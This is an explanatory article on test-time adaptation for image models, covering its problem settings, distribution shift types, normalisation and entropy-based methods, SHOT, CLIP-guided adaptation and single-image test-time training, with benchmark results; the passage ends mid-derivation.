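# The problem settings of test-time adaptation

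## What a test-time adaptation setting specifies

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that change a trained model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Researchers developed it mainly for image recognition, where accuracy drops when the inputs stop resembling the training data. They study it under several sets of rules, called settings, which specify what a method may use, when it must predict, and what it may keep. A result from one setting may not hold in another.

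### A road detector in fog

A self-driving car may use a detector that draws boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians. If the detector was trained on labelled photographs of streets in clear weather, fog presents it with lower contrast and fainter distant objects, and nobody is available to label the new images. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a recent detector, RF-DETR, trained on the urban driving scenes of Cityscapes and tested on a version of Cityscapes with artificial fog. Without adaptation, the detector reached a mean average precision of 56.1 in fog, on a scale from 0 to 100 where finding more objects raises the score and drawing false boxes lowers it. After adapting to unlabelled foggy images, one at a time and in a single pass, it reached 57.6. Training on labelled fog gave 60.8, so adaptation achieved about a third of the gain that labels would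 have given. The older adaptive detectors in the same comparison scored 45.5 at best, but most of that difference comes from RF-DETR itself, which beat them all before any adaptation.

Real weather is more varied. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, drove around Switzerland for several days and collected 4,006 road images in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, with the same 19 object classes as Cityscapes. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives scores for an unadapted Cityscapes model that assigns a class to every pixel: 69.1 in fog, 59.7 in rain, 57.8 in snow and only 40.3 at night. (The measure is the overlap between predicted and true regions, in per cent, averaged over classes.)

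The clear-weather photographs are usually called the *source data*, the model trained on them, before any adaptation, is the *source model*, and the unlabelled images that arrive after deployment are the *target data*.

### What can shift

The source data consist of inputs x and labels y drawn from a joint distribution p(x, y). The target data may follow a different one, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. A joint distribution factors as either p(x) p(y | x) or p(y) p(x | y), so shifts can be classified by which factor changes.

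Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. In the standard example, fog changes how a car looks in an image, but the correct label is still "car". Under *label shift*, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra et al., 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, then used in a region where the disease is common. The proportion of diseased patients is higher than in training, but healthy and diseased patients each look the same as before.

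The third type is *conditional shift*, in which the class proportions stay the same but the appearance of a class changes, for example when "car" meant mostly sedans in training but means mostly trucks in use. The fourth is *concept shift*, in which p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a road surface whose features indicated "safe" when dry but indicate "unsafe" when wet. The example works only if wetness does not change the features. Test-time adaptation cannot correct a pure concept shift, because unlabelled inputs contain no evidence of it. All four types assume that source and target have the same classes.

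Xiao and Snoek (2024) observe in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* that most methods address covariate shift. Deployment seldom involves covariate shift alone. When a car leaves the city for a foggy motorway, its camera images become greyer and also show fewer pedestrians.

### Normalisation, entropy and pseudo-labels

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. Such a layer takes a feature x, one number in the network's internal description of an image, and computes

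x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

z = γ x̂ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. At deployment, the layer uses fixed values that summarise the training data.

Those fixed values no longer fit when the images are foggy. Suppose a feature had mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in clear weather, but has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 in fog. With the stored values, the layer turns an average foggy reading into (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of the 1 that later layers were trained on. Recomputing μ and σ from foggy images restores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the prediction for one image then depends on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy had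 ruled this out for deployment, where they wanted the output to depend only on the input.

An adaptation method can also train γ and β on the target data. That takes a loss, and without labels the loss has to come from the model's own output. A widely used choice is the entropy of the prediction,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and natural logarithms, a confident prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has entropy 0.39, and a hesitant one of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) has entropy 1.09, just under the maximum of 1.10. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, a method that trains γ and β to lower this number, found that on corrupted photographs the low-entropy predictions were more often correct. But the true class appears nowhere in the formula. A model that puts 0.90 on the wrong class has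 an entropy of 0.39 as well, and a step that lowers it makes the error more confident.

A *pseudo-label* is the model's own predicted class, which a method treats as the true label in an ordinary training step. Methods often first discard predictions below a confidence threshold, which Abedi and colleagues set at 0.3.

### The corruption benchmarks

Comparisons between methods mostly use three sets of artificially corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, spanning 1,000 classes. The types fall into noise, blur, weather and digital groups. For fog, a weather type, an algorithm generates a different cloud for each image. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to two sets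 of 10,000 small test images, with 10 and 100 classes respectively.

Hendrycks and Dietterich intended these sets for testing finished networks and discouraged training on the corruptions. Adaptation methods do train on them, but without labels and only once the test has begun. The original score combines all five severities, while adaptation papers commonly report only severity 5. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) both do this.

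Since every damaged photograph keeps its original label, the benchmarks isolate covariate shift, and methods that repair normalisation do well on them. Yu and colleagues found that replacing only the stored μ and σ with those of the current batch of 64 images raised accuracy from 56.5 to 79.0 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and from 18.2 to 31.7 per cent on ImageNet-C. The same change did not produce comparable gains on datasets where the shift is from photographs to sketches or clip art.

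A benchmark of this kind also does not specify how the images arrive. Earlier work started from a fresh copy of the source model for each corruption type. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), which introduced the method CoTTA, used the same images in a different setting, where a single model goes through all the types in sequence.

### Adaptation as a sequence of weights

Call the source weights θ₀. When an input or a batch xₜ arrives, a typical method computes a loss L from it and takes a step of size α against the gradient:

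θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ₋₁)

Adaptation is then a sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and much of what distinguishes the settings comes down to where a step starts and which weights make the prediction. In the formula above, each step builds on the one before. If the method resets after every batch, the step starts from the source weights each time,

θₜ = θ₀ − α ∇L(xₜ; θ₀),

and nothing builds up. If the whole target set is in storage, the method can run through it many times and make all its predictions with the final weights.

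Online methods can predict a batch before or after updating on it. Yu and colleagues define the prediction for a batch as coming from θₜ, after the step on that batch. Tent by default predicts first and then takes the gradient step, so the step affects predictions only from the next batch on. Some methods replace normalisation statistics or store past examples in a memory instead of updating weights by gradient. For those, θ stands for whatever the method changes.

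### The questions that define a setting

A test-time adaptation setting specifies how much of the source data remains available during deployment. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) arranges methods on a scale. *Source-dependent* methods keep the labelled training data. *Source-light* methods keep a small amount of information about it, such as the mean and variance of the training images' features. *Source-free* methods keep only the source model. The boundary between source-light and source-free is partly a convention, because the feature statistics stored in a batch normalisation layer also come from the source data, but researchers count them as part of the model.

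A setting also specifies whether the model needs special preparation during training. *Test-time training* adds a self-supervised task to the original training, such as predicting an image's rotation, and continues that task on the target data. It does not need source data at deployment, but it cannot start from a model that someone else has already trained. *Fully test-time adaptation* uses only an off-the-shelf model and the incoming inputs. Wang and colleagues, who named this setting in the Tent paper, point out that a model's distributor may withhold the training data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit.

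Settings also differ in how many inputs each update uses. A large batch gives steady estimates of μ and σ and makes the gradient less noisy. But a car's camera delivers images one by one, so filling a batch takes time. In *single-sample adaptation*, each update uses one input, whether or not the update is kept.

A setting also specifies when predictions are due. A car has to brake for the pedestrian in the current frame, so its detector must work *online*, giving each prediction before it sees later inputs. A hospital re-reading an archive of scans could wait, and *source-free domain adaptation* is the setting for such cases. The method has the whole target set, may pass over it many times, and predicts at the end. Some experiments don't fit neatly into one setting. Abedi and colleagues adapted their detector online but scored it on a separate set of foggy images, so the figure of 57.6 measures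 the adapted detector's performance on those images, not the predictions it made while adapting.

The distribution of a stream may stay fixed or change. Each condition with its own distribution, such as fog or night, is called a *domain*, and many experiments present one domain at a time. *Continual test-time adaptation* is online adaptation to a stream whose distribution changes, with no signal of when it changes. Maharana and colleagues list the patterns that researchers have tried: abrupt switches at regular intervals, gradual transitions, domains of unpredictable length, and domains that recur. The order of the classes can vary independently of the domain. In a *temporally correlated stream*, neighbouring inputs tend to share a class or a scene, as consecutive frames of a drive do. The annotated ACDC images come from driving video, but any two from the same recording are at least 20 seconds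 or 50 metres apart, which removes much of this similarity.

Finally, a setting specifies how long an update lasts. With *persistent weights*, what the model learns on one foggy street helps on the next, but its mistakes carry over too. A model that trains on its own wrong predictions tends to make more of them, which is called *error accumulation*. In the worst case, this leads to *collapse*, where the model predicts only a few classes for all inputs. An *episodic reset* limits the damage by returning the model to the source weights after a fixed unit, either one input or one whole domain, but it also discards what was useful. Resetting after each domain requires a signal that the domain has ended, which a benchmark provides but real driving generally does not.

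A test-time adaptation setting specifies how many inputs inform an update and how long that update lasts. Niu and colleagues call these the *supervision horizon* and the *persistence horizon*, and treat them as independent choices. They are easy to confuse because methods that learn from a single image often reset after it. But an update can come from one input or a batch, and in either case it can be discarded or kept. MEMO, which compares altered copies of one photograph, learns from one input and then resets. Abedi and colleagues' detector also learns from one input but keeps the update. Normalisation statistics can be recomputed for a single batch and then discarded, while Tent's changes to γ and β usually carry over from batch to batch. Even with Tent, the experimenter may either reset the weights between domains or let them carry over, so the method's name alone does not specify the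 setting.

### The main settings and their names

| Setting | Source data during adaptation | Inputs per update | Predictions due | Stream | Life of an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation (for contrast) | Labelled source data | Batches from a stored target set | After adaptation | One fixed domain | Permanent |
| Source-free domain adaptation | None | Batches from a stored target set, many passes | After adaptation | One fixed domain | Through the final predictions |
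| Single-sample adaptation | Usually none | One | At once | Any | One input, or longer |
| Fully test-time adaptation, as usually tested | None | Usually a batch | At once | One domain at a time | Until the domain ends |
| Continual test-time adaptation | None, or a remnant | A batch or one | At once | Changes without a signal | The whole stream |
| Adaptation to temporally correlated streams | None, or a remnant | A batch, sometimes with stored earlier inputs | At once | Neighbouring inputs alike; domain may also change | Usually the whole stream |

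The rows overlap. Abedi and colleagues' detector, for one, belongs under both single-sample and fully test-time adaptation.

The names are not standard either, and the most confusing is "test-time adaptation" itself. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, use it for the whole field, including source-free domain adaptation, which they rename "test-time domain adaptation". Xiao and Snoek exclude source-free domain adaptation and reserve the term for adaptation that happens along with inference. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, call source-free domain adaptation "offline" test-time adaptation, as do Niu and colleagues. Wang, Luo and colleagues also include a reset after each domain in their definition of online adaptation, so they classify a method that carries its weights across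 domains as continual.

The meaning of "fully test-time adaptation" has also drifted. In the Tent paper, the phrase means that the method has only a trained model and target inputs to work with, and it covers both offline and online updates. Yu and colleagues use it as a synonym for online adaptation. Such differences in usage can change which results count as test-time adaptation. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, CoTTA reached 38.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C in one online pass and 46.6 per cent with ten passes over the same images. Both results qualify under Liang and colleagues' definition of test-time adaptation, but only the first qualifies under Xiao and Snoek's.

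## Source-free adaptation to a whole target set (from 2016)

Test-time adaptation grew out of domain adaptation, which originally assumed that the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data were both available. A method could compare the two sets directly and train the network until their features had similar distributions. In source-free domain adaptation, a method has only the source model and a stored target set, without the source data.

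### Why researchers gave up the source data

Researchers at Xerox Research Centre Europe did the early work, for practical reasons. Csurka, Chidlovskii and Clinchant (2015) considered the case where source examples soon become unavailable and only a summary of them remains, such as the mean of each class, in *Adapted Domain Specific Class Means*. Chidlovskii, Clinchant and Csurka (2016) explained in *Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Domain Data* that laws and contracts routinely restrict what a data owner can share with a customer, but that the owner can often still share a classifier trained on the data. Volpi (2023) traces source-free adaptation to the 2016 paper in the conference tutorial *Test-time Adaptation*.

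The same researchers measured how much worse adaptation works without the source data. In *Transductive Adaptation of Black Box Predictions*, Clinchant, Csurka and Chidlovskii (2016) took a classifier that returned only class scores and combined those scores with the word features of each target document in a single vector. They then computed the linear map that best restores these vectors after most of their entries are randomly deleted. The map has to use the words to restore a deleted score, so it captures which words go with which class in the target documents. The restored scores replace the original ones.

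The main test used Amazon reviews. A classifier trained to separate positive from negative reviews of one kind of product, such as books, was applied to reviews of another kind, such as electronics. Over 12 such pairs, the source-free method raised average accuracy from 79.85 to 83.73 per cent. A version that had the source reviews, but used only words common to both sets, reached 83.4 per cent. When the source-free method also ignored words absent from the source reviews, it reached 81.44 per cent. The lack of source data therefore lowered accuracy by about two points, and using the new words in the target reviews made up for that loss.

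Papers on deep networks gave further reasons to adapt without the source data. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020), which introduced the method SHOT, cites size as well as privacy. The source images of the VisDA-C benchmark take up 7,885 megabytes, while the model trained on them takes up 173. A longer version of that work, *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020), cites the European Union's data protection regulation. *Source Free Domain Adaptation with Image Translation* (2020) adds the intellectual property of whoever collected the data, and *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Fang, Yap and colleagues, 2023) adds the computation that very large source sets require.

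Withholding the source data does not guarantee that they stay private. *Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that sharing a model's weights exposes it to model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct training data from the model.

### How SHOT works

SHOT is short for "source hypothesis transfer", where the hypothesis is the network's final classifier. The network's encoder g turns an image into 256 features, and the classifier turns those features into a probability for each of K classes.

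The procedure begins by training the source model with label smoothing. In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. With label smoothing, it is (1 − α) + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others, where K is the number of classes and α = 0.1. For 65 classes, these targets are 0.9015 and 0.0015. Liang, Hu and Feng chose label smoothing because it encourages the features of each class to form a tight cluster, well separated from the rest.

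From here on, SHOT does not use the source data. It freezes the classifier, which still encodes where each class lay among the source features, and trains only the encoder. The target features have to move to where the classifier expects them. The loss is

L(g) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) − H(p̄) − (β/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(ŷᵢ)

Here n is the number of target images, pᵢ is the prediction for image i, p̄ is the average prediction, H is entropy, ŷᵢ is a pseudo-label and β is a weight, set to 0.3 for photographs of objects.

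Minimising the first term makes each prediction confident, but the model can do this trivially by assigning every image to the same class. The second term prevents this because it is lower when the average prediction, p̄, is spread across the classes. With three classes, if the model assigns every image to "car" with probability 1, p̄ is (1, 0, 0) and both terms are 0. If it is just as confident but divides the images equally among the classes, the first term is still 0 and the second is −1.10, so the loss is lower.

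A confident and diverse set of predictions can still be wrong. Liang, Hu and Feng give the example of an image from the second of five classes, for which the model predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The first term would push this towards certainty in the first class. The third term can correct it, because its pseudo-labels come from the layout of the target features. SHOT computes a centroid for each class k,

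cₖ = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) g(xᵢ) / Σᵢ pᵢ(k),

which is the average of all target features, weighted by how probable the model considers class k for each image. Every image then takes the label of its nearest centroid. SHOT recomputes the centroids from these labels, assigns the images once more, and uses the result as ŷᵢ. If the ambiguous image lies among images of the second class, it gets the second label even though the classifier preferred the first.

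SHOT computes new pseudo-labels at the start of each pass over the target set and then trains in batches of 64 images. After at most 15 passes, the final model labels the whole set.

### What SHOT achieved

Liang, Hu and Feng tested SHOT on several benchmarks. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Pairing each domain as source with each of the others as target gives 12 tasks. VisDA-C has 12 classes, with 152,000 rendered images of 3D models as the source and 55,000 real photographs as the target. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over tasks for Office-Home and over classes for VisDA-C.

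| | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model without adaptation | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| First term only (confidence) | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| First and second terms (confidence and diversity) | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| Full SHOT | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison, with source data | 67.6 | 76.4 |

Most of the gain comes from combining the confidence and diversity terms. On Office-Home, the confidence term alone left the model worse than no adaptation. The centroids contributed less. On VisDA-C, pseudo-labels taken straight from the classifier gave the same 82.9 as centroid-based ones when combined with the other two terms.

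SHOT beat the methods that used source data, but on Office-Home part of its lead came from a more accurate starting model. Before adaptation, its source model scored 60.2%, against 46.1% for the network in the earlier papers. The VisDA-C result is more convincing, since SHOT started lower there than the earlier methods' network (46.6% against 52.4%) and still finished higher. Adaptation raised SHOT's average accuracy on VisDA-C, but not its accuracy on every class. Accuracy on trucks rose from 8.0% to 58.2%, while accuracy on cars fell from 67.6% to 57.3%.

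The diversity term also assumes that the classes are about equally common in the target set. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attracting and Dispersing*, object that this is rarely true, in current benchmarks or in practice. Liang, Hu and Feng themselves dropped the term when only 25 of the 65 Office-Home classes occurred in the target set. With that change and the removal of very small clusters, SHOT raised accuracy from 62.8% to 79.3%. But this change requires knowing that classes are missing, and unlabelled data do not include that information.

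Results on objects also don't carry over reliably to other kinds of data. *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2023) applied established methods to a bird species classifier trained on song recordings. The methods' ranking differed considerably from their ranking on image benchmarks, and some did worse than the unadapted model. Under extreme shifts, the model's confidence dropped sharply, which is a problem for any method that trains on entropy.

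### What a complete target set makes possible

SHOT estimates its centroids from the whole target set, and a single batch could not replace that set. For example, a batch of 64 images cannot include all 65 Office-Home classes. Yang and colleagues' method stores the features and predictions of all target images, looks up each image's nearest neighbours, and trains the model to give neighbours similar predictions and other images different ones. It reached 88.0 on VisDA-C. The diversity term, however, does not need the whole set. Yang and colleagues note that implementations compute the average prediction from the current batch, so an online method can also use the term.

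Storing the target set also allows repeated passes over it. One pass over the VisDA-C photographs in batches of 64 gives about 860 updates, and 15 passes give nearly 13,000.

An offline method can also revise its earlier predictions, whereas a car's detector cannot go back to a frame that has passed. SHOT++, the extended method from the longer paper, sorts the whole target set by the entropy of SHOT's predictions. It treats the images with confident predictions as labelled examples and trains on them together with the remaining images, so an image with an uncertain prediction can get a new label because of images that came after it.

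These benefits depend on having enough target data. On Office, an older benchmark with 31 classes, SHOT did worse than the best earlier method when the target was one of the two small domains. It scored 90.1 against 95.7 when adapting from Amazon product images to webcam images. Liang, Hu and Feng suggest that SHOT needs a relatively large target set.

A model adapted offline can also be used on new images from the same domain. Volpi distinguishes *transductive* evaluation, which scores a model on the same data it adapted to, from *inductive* evaluation, which uses other data from the same domain. The Office-Home and VisDA-C scores are transductive. For handwritten and printed digits, Liang, Hu and Feng used SHOT to adapt models to one part of the target data and scored them on another. Average accuracy over three tasks rose from 79.3% to 98.3%, close to the 98.8% reached by training with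 target labels. A hospital could therefore adapt a model to last year's scans and use it on new ones, as long as they resemble the old.

### How much access to the source remains

Source-light methods, such as the 2015 method that uses class means, fall between full access to the source data and none. The longer SHOT paper describes a later example that needs the mean and variance of the source features for every class. With 65 classes and 256 features, these statistics come to 33,280 numbers, compared with more than 20 million weights in a network like the one SHOT used for Office-Home. A method can also keep a measure of how much each weight matters to the source task, which EATA (2022) computes in advance and uses to limit changes to the weights.

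The drawback of a remnant is that somebody with the source data, or similar data, has to compute it. The owner of a hospital's records could release class means along with a model, but a user who downloads a model after its training data are gone cannot obtain its class means.

Source-free methods also differ in how much access to the source model they need. Fang and colleagues call a method *white-box* if it uses the model's weights, as SHOT does, and *black-box* if it only submits inputs and receives predictions, as the Xerox researchers' method did in 2016. Black-box access reveals less about the source data and lets the target model have a different architecture from the source model.

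With white-box access, a method can try to rebuild part of what the owner withheld. Fang and colleagues describe methods that use the stored batch normalisation statistics to redraw target images in the style of the source images. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) estimates the mean and covariance of each source class from the weights alone, by looking for distributions whose samples the classifier would label correctly. The paper presents this as a way to work under a "strict" source-free rule, though the method still relies on class statistics, which it infers instead of receiving. Inferring them also weakens the privacy argument, since the 2024 paper on black-box adaptation considers inversion attacks a particular risk for methods that estimate the source distribution.

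### Whether a source-free method may dictate the source training

Some methods use no source data during adaptation but require a specially trained source model. *Universal Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2020) trains the source model to reject unfamiliar inputs, using artificial negative examples made by combining regions from pairs of source images. *Concurrent Subsidiary Supervision for Unsupervised Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2022) adds a second task, sticker classification, to the source training and continues it on the target data.

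SHOT has milder requirements for the source model, which are label smoothing and particular kinds of normalisation in the last layers. Liang, Hu and Feng found that label smoothing and weight normalisation improved the result after adaptation but could lower the accuracy of the unadapted source model, so an owner who wants the best model for the source domain might use neither.

SHOT can work without this preparation, at least in the one case tested. It adapted a standard ImageNet network, trained by others, to Caltech, a smaller set of object photographs with only some of the ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 83.3%, about the same as the 83.2% reached by a method that also used the ImageNet training images.

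All of these methods are source-free under the definition used here, because none uses source data during adaptation. Whether a method is usable in practice depends on why the source data are missing. If the obstacle is privacy or transfer costs, the data's owner can train the model as the method requires and release only the model. If the model comes from a stranger, the user cannot have it retrained, so the method must work with an off-the-shelf model. Fully test-time adaptation includes this requirement in its definition.

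### Guidance from large pretrained models

Many recent methods use a large general-purpose model in addition to the source model and the target set. This is usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a bicycle", so it needs the names of the classes but no labelled examples.

*Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DIFO++, which adapts for 15 passes, each with two stages. The first stage keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adjusts the text prompts to maximise the mutual information between CLIP's predictions and those of the model being adapted. The second stage trains that model to agree with the adjusted CLIP, concentrating on images for which its predictions are still uncertain. Pseudo-labels for these images are a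 weighted mixture of both models' stored predictions. Like SHOT, DIFO++ includes a term that favours equal class proportions.

DIFO++ reached 84.5 on Office-Home and 90.5 on VisDA-C. On Office-Home, Tang and colleagues give 71.9 for SHOT and treat SiLAN's 73.6 as the best earlier result without CLIP, although their table also lists 80.3 for UCon-SFDA, which does not use CLIP either. Much of the improvement comes from CLIP itself. When Tang and colleagues gave SHOT CLIP's image encoder, its Office-Home score rose to 79.5, which covers 7.6 of the 12.6 points between SHOT and DIFO++. But the same change lowered the VisDA-C score of Yang and colleagues' method from 88.0 to 82.6.

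CLIP did not prevent the model from forgetting its source domain. After DIFO++ adapted a model from art images to clip art, the model's accuracy on the art images fell from 92.6% to 79.5%.

*Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) extends the idea by taking guidance from several large models at once. *Dual-Stream Semantic Guidance with Prototype Anchor Calibration for Source-Fully-Free Adaptation* (2026) adds the term "source-fully-free" for a setting with models that combine vision and language.

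Adaptation with CLIP is still source-free in the strict sense, because the labelled source images stay out of reach, and it doesn't reduce their owner's privacy. But CLIP brings in knowledge from a vast number of other images, some of which may well resemble the target set. SHOT also used outside images, though to a lesser extent, because its encoder for photographs started from weights trained on ImageNet. Unlike those weights, CLIP can do the target task without any source model. Unadapted, it scored 76.1 on Office-Home, above SHOT and SiLAN, and 82.9 on VisDA-C, the same as SHOT's original result.

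A method guided by CLIP therefore has to beat CLIP as well as the source model. DIFO++ beats CLIP by 8.4 points on Office-Home and 7.6 on VisDA-C, and no fixed weighting of the source model's and CLIP's predictions matched it. These results don't show how much of the gain depends on the source model and how much comes from training on the target images. Separating the two would require adapting CLIP to the same images without a source model.

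## Adapting to a single input (from 2019)

SHOT finds its class centroids by comparing thousands of target images with one another. A model that has to learn from one image and label it immediately has no other target images to compare it with, so the training signal has to come from that image and the weights the model already has.

### An auxiliary task

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020; in circulation since 2019) used a task that needs no human labels. A program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle.

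The network has the shape of a Y. Its early layers, with weights θₑ, feed two branches. The branch with weights θₘ names the object, and the branch with weights θₛ predicts the rotation. Training on the source data minimises the sum of the two losses. At deployment the object's class is unknown, but the rotation loss lₛ needs no human label, so the method can go on lowering it for the new image x:

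θₑ(x) = arg min lₛ(x; θₛ, θₑ), taken over θₑ

The object branch then makes its prediction from the adjusted early layers.

It is not obvious that getting better at rotation should help with naming objects. To first order, a small step of size η on the rotation loss changes the object loss lₘ as follows:

lₘ(θ − η∇lₛ) ≈ lₘ(θ) − η ∇lₘ · ∇lₛ

The step therefore helps when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth convex losses. The losses of deep networks are not convex, but the pattern held on CIFAR-10-C, where the inner product of the gradients correlated at 0.93 with the improvement in error over 75 test sets (15 corruption types at five severities). A user cannot check the condition on a new image, because ∇lₘ depends on the missing label.

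The auxiliary task also has to suit the image. Adaptation did not help with aeroplanes in video frames, and Sun and colleagues found two likely reasons. Many of those frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and when a plane is in open sky, even a person often cannot tell which way up the picture should be.

### Discarding the update or keeping it

The standard version of test-time training takes ten gradient steps on random crops and flips of one image, predicts, and discards the new weights. The online version takes one step per image and starts from the weights updated on the previous image. Both learn from one image at a time, so comparing them isolates the effect of keeping the update.

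That effect was small on VID-Robust, a set of frames from 1,109 short video clips. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A small CIFAR-10 network classified frames from the seven classes that VID-Robust shares with CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet network classified frames from all 30 classes.

| | Seven classes | All 30 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 41.4 | 62.7 |
| Joint training on both tasks, no adaptation | 42.4 | 63.5 |
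| Standard test-time training | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| Online test-time training | 45.4 | 64.3 |

Joint training is the fair baseline because its model is trained the same way. The standard version beat it by 2.8 points on seven classes but by only 0.3 on all 30. Some of the class results may also rest on very few images. For example, accuracy on ships rose from 66.7 to 77.8 per cent, which would match going from six to seven correct out of nine.

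The frames come from video, but Sun and colleagues tested on one anchor frame per clip, so the online model did not process consecutive frames.

Keeping the update mattered far more on corrupted images. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the online version improved on joint training by more than 24 points for each of the three noise types and by 38 points for pixelation. On ImageNet-C it more than tripled accuracy for many corruption types, and accuracy was still rising at the end of the 50,000 images. On 13 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the online version also beat a domain adaptation method that had access to the labelled source data and the whole unlabelled test set. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the domain adaptation method needing features that suit both source and target, while the online model can forget the source.

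These streams favoured keeping weight updates between images. Each contained a single corruption type, so what the model learned from one image applied to the next. Sun and colleagues also shuffled the test set, which mixed the classes. In one experiment, they gradually increased the noise instead of keeping conditions fixed, and the online version still beat both joint training and the standard version.

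### Normalisation statistics from one image

An off-the-shelf model can adapt through batch normalisation without an auxiliary task, because a layer accepts new values of μ and σ without any training. Given a single image, the layer computes these values over all positions in it. Those positions show only one scene, so the values reflect what the image depicts as well as any fog or noise. In *SITA*, Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021) tried replacing the stored statistics completely with those of one image. Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 20.5 to 0.3 per cent, whereas Yu and colleagues had raised it using batches of 64.

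A weighted mixture works better. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, treat the stored source statistics as if they came from N images and combine them with the statistics of the n test images at hand:

μ = N/(N+n) μₛ + n/(N+n) μₜ

σ² = N/(N+n) σₛ² + n/(N+n) σₜ²

With N = 16 and n = 1, the source statistics have a weight of 16/17, or 0.94, and the test image has 1/17, or 0.06. In the earlier fog example, the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in clear weather. If the one foggy image has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, the mixed mean is (16 × 5 + 3)/17 = 4.88 and the mixed variance is (16 × 4 + 0.25)/17 = 3.78, which gives a standard deviation of 1.94. An average foggy reading then becomes (3 − 4.88)/1.94 = −0.97, compared with −1 using the source statistics alone.

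This correction is tiny, but it applies in every normalisation layer. Schneider and colleagues measured its effect by mean corruption error, which divides a model's errors on ImageNet-C by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results over the corruption types. Using one image lowered the score of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 76.7 to 71.4. Using all the images of each corruption lowered it to 62.2, so one image gave more than a third of that improvement. Without the source statistics (N = 0), it took about eight images to do better than no adaptation.

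Khurana and colleagues made the single-image case a separate setting, SITA. A method must not use source data, must adapt to each image without waiting for others, and must not carry the adapted model over to later images. It should also run almost as fast as the original model and need no tuning at test time.

Their method, AugBN, makes altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. It computes μₜ and σₜ from the original and the copies, with half the weight on the original and half shared among the copies. It then mixes in the source statistics with a weight λ. The mixture with N = 16 corresponds to λ = 0.94, while AugBN used 0.9 on ImageNet-C and 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C. To avoid choosing λ by hand, an extension tries eight values, keeps the three predictions with the lowest entropy, and takes a majority vote. It uses entropy only to select predictions and doesn't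 change the model's weights.

| Accuracy in per cent | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.4 | 20.5 |
| Mixture with N = 16 | 65.1 | 24.5 |
| AugBN | 71.8 | 25.0 |
| AugBN with the vote over λ | 73.1 | 25.5 |

On ImageNet-C, the altered copies added little to the plain mixture. The larger gain on CIFAR-10-C may come partly from the lower λ, which gave the test image about five times as much weight.

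### The entropy of one prediction

The other obvious option for an off-the-shelf model is to lower entropy, as Tent does on batches. But Wang and colleagues point out that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by giving all the probability to the class that is already most probable.

The gradient shows why. Let zₖ be the network's raw score for class k, before the scores become probabilities. Then

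∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ (log pₖ + H)

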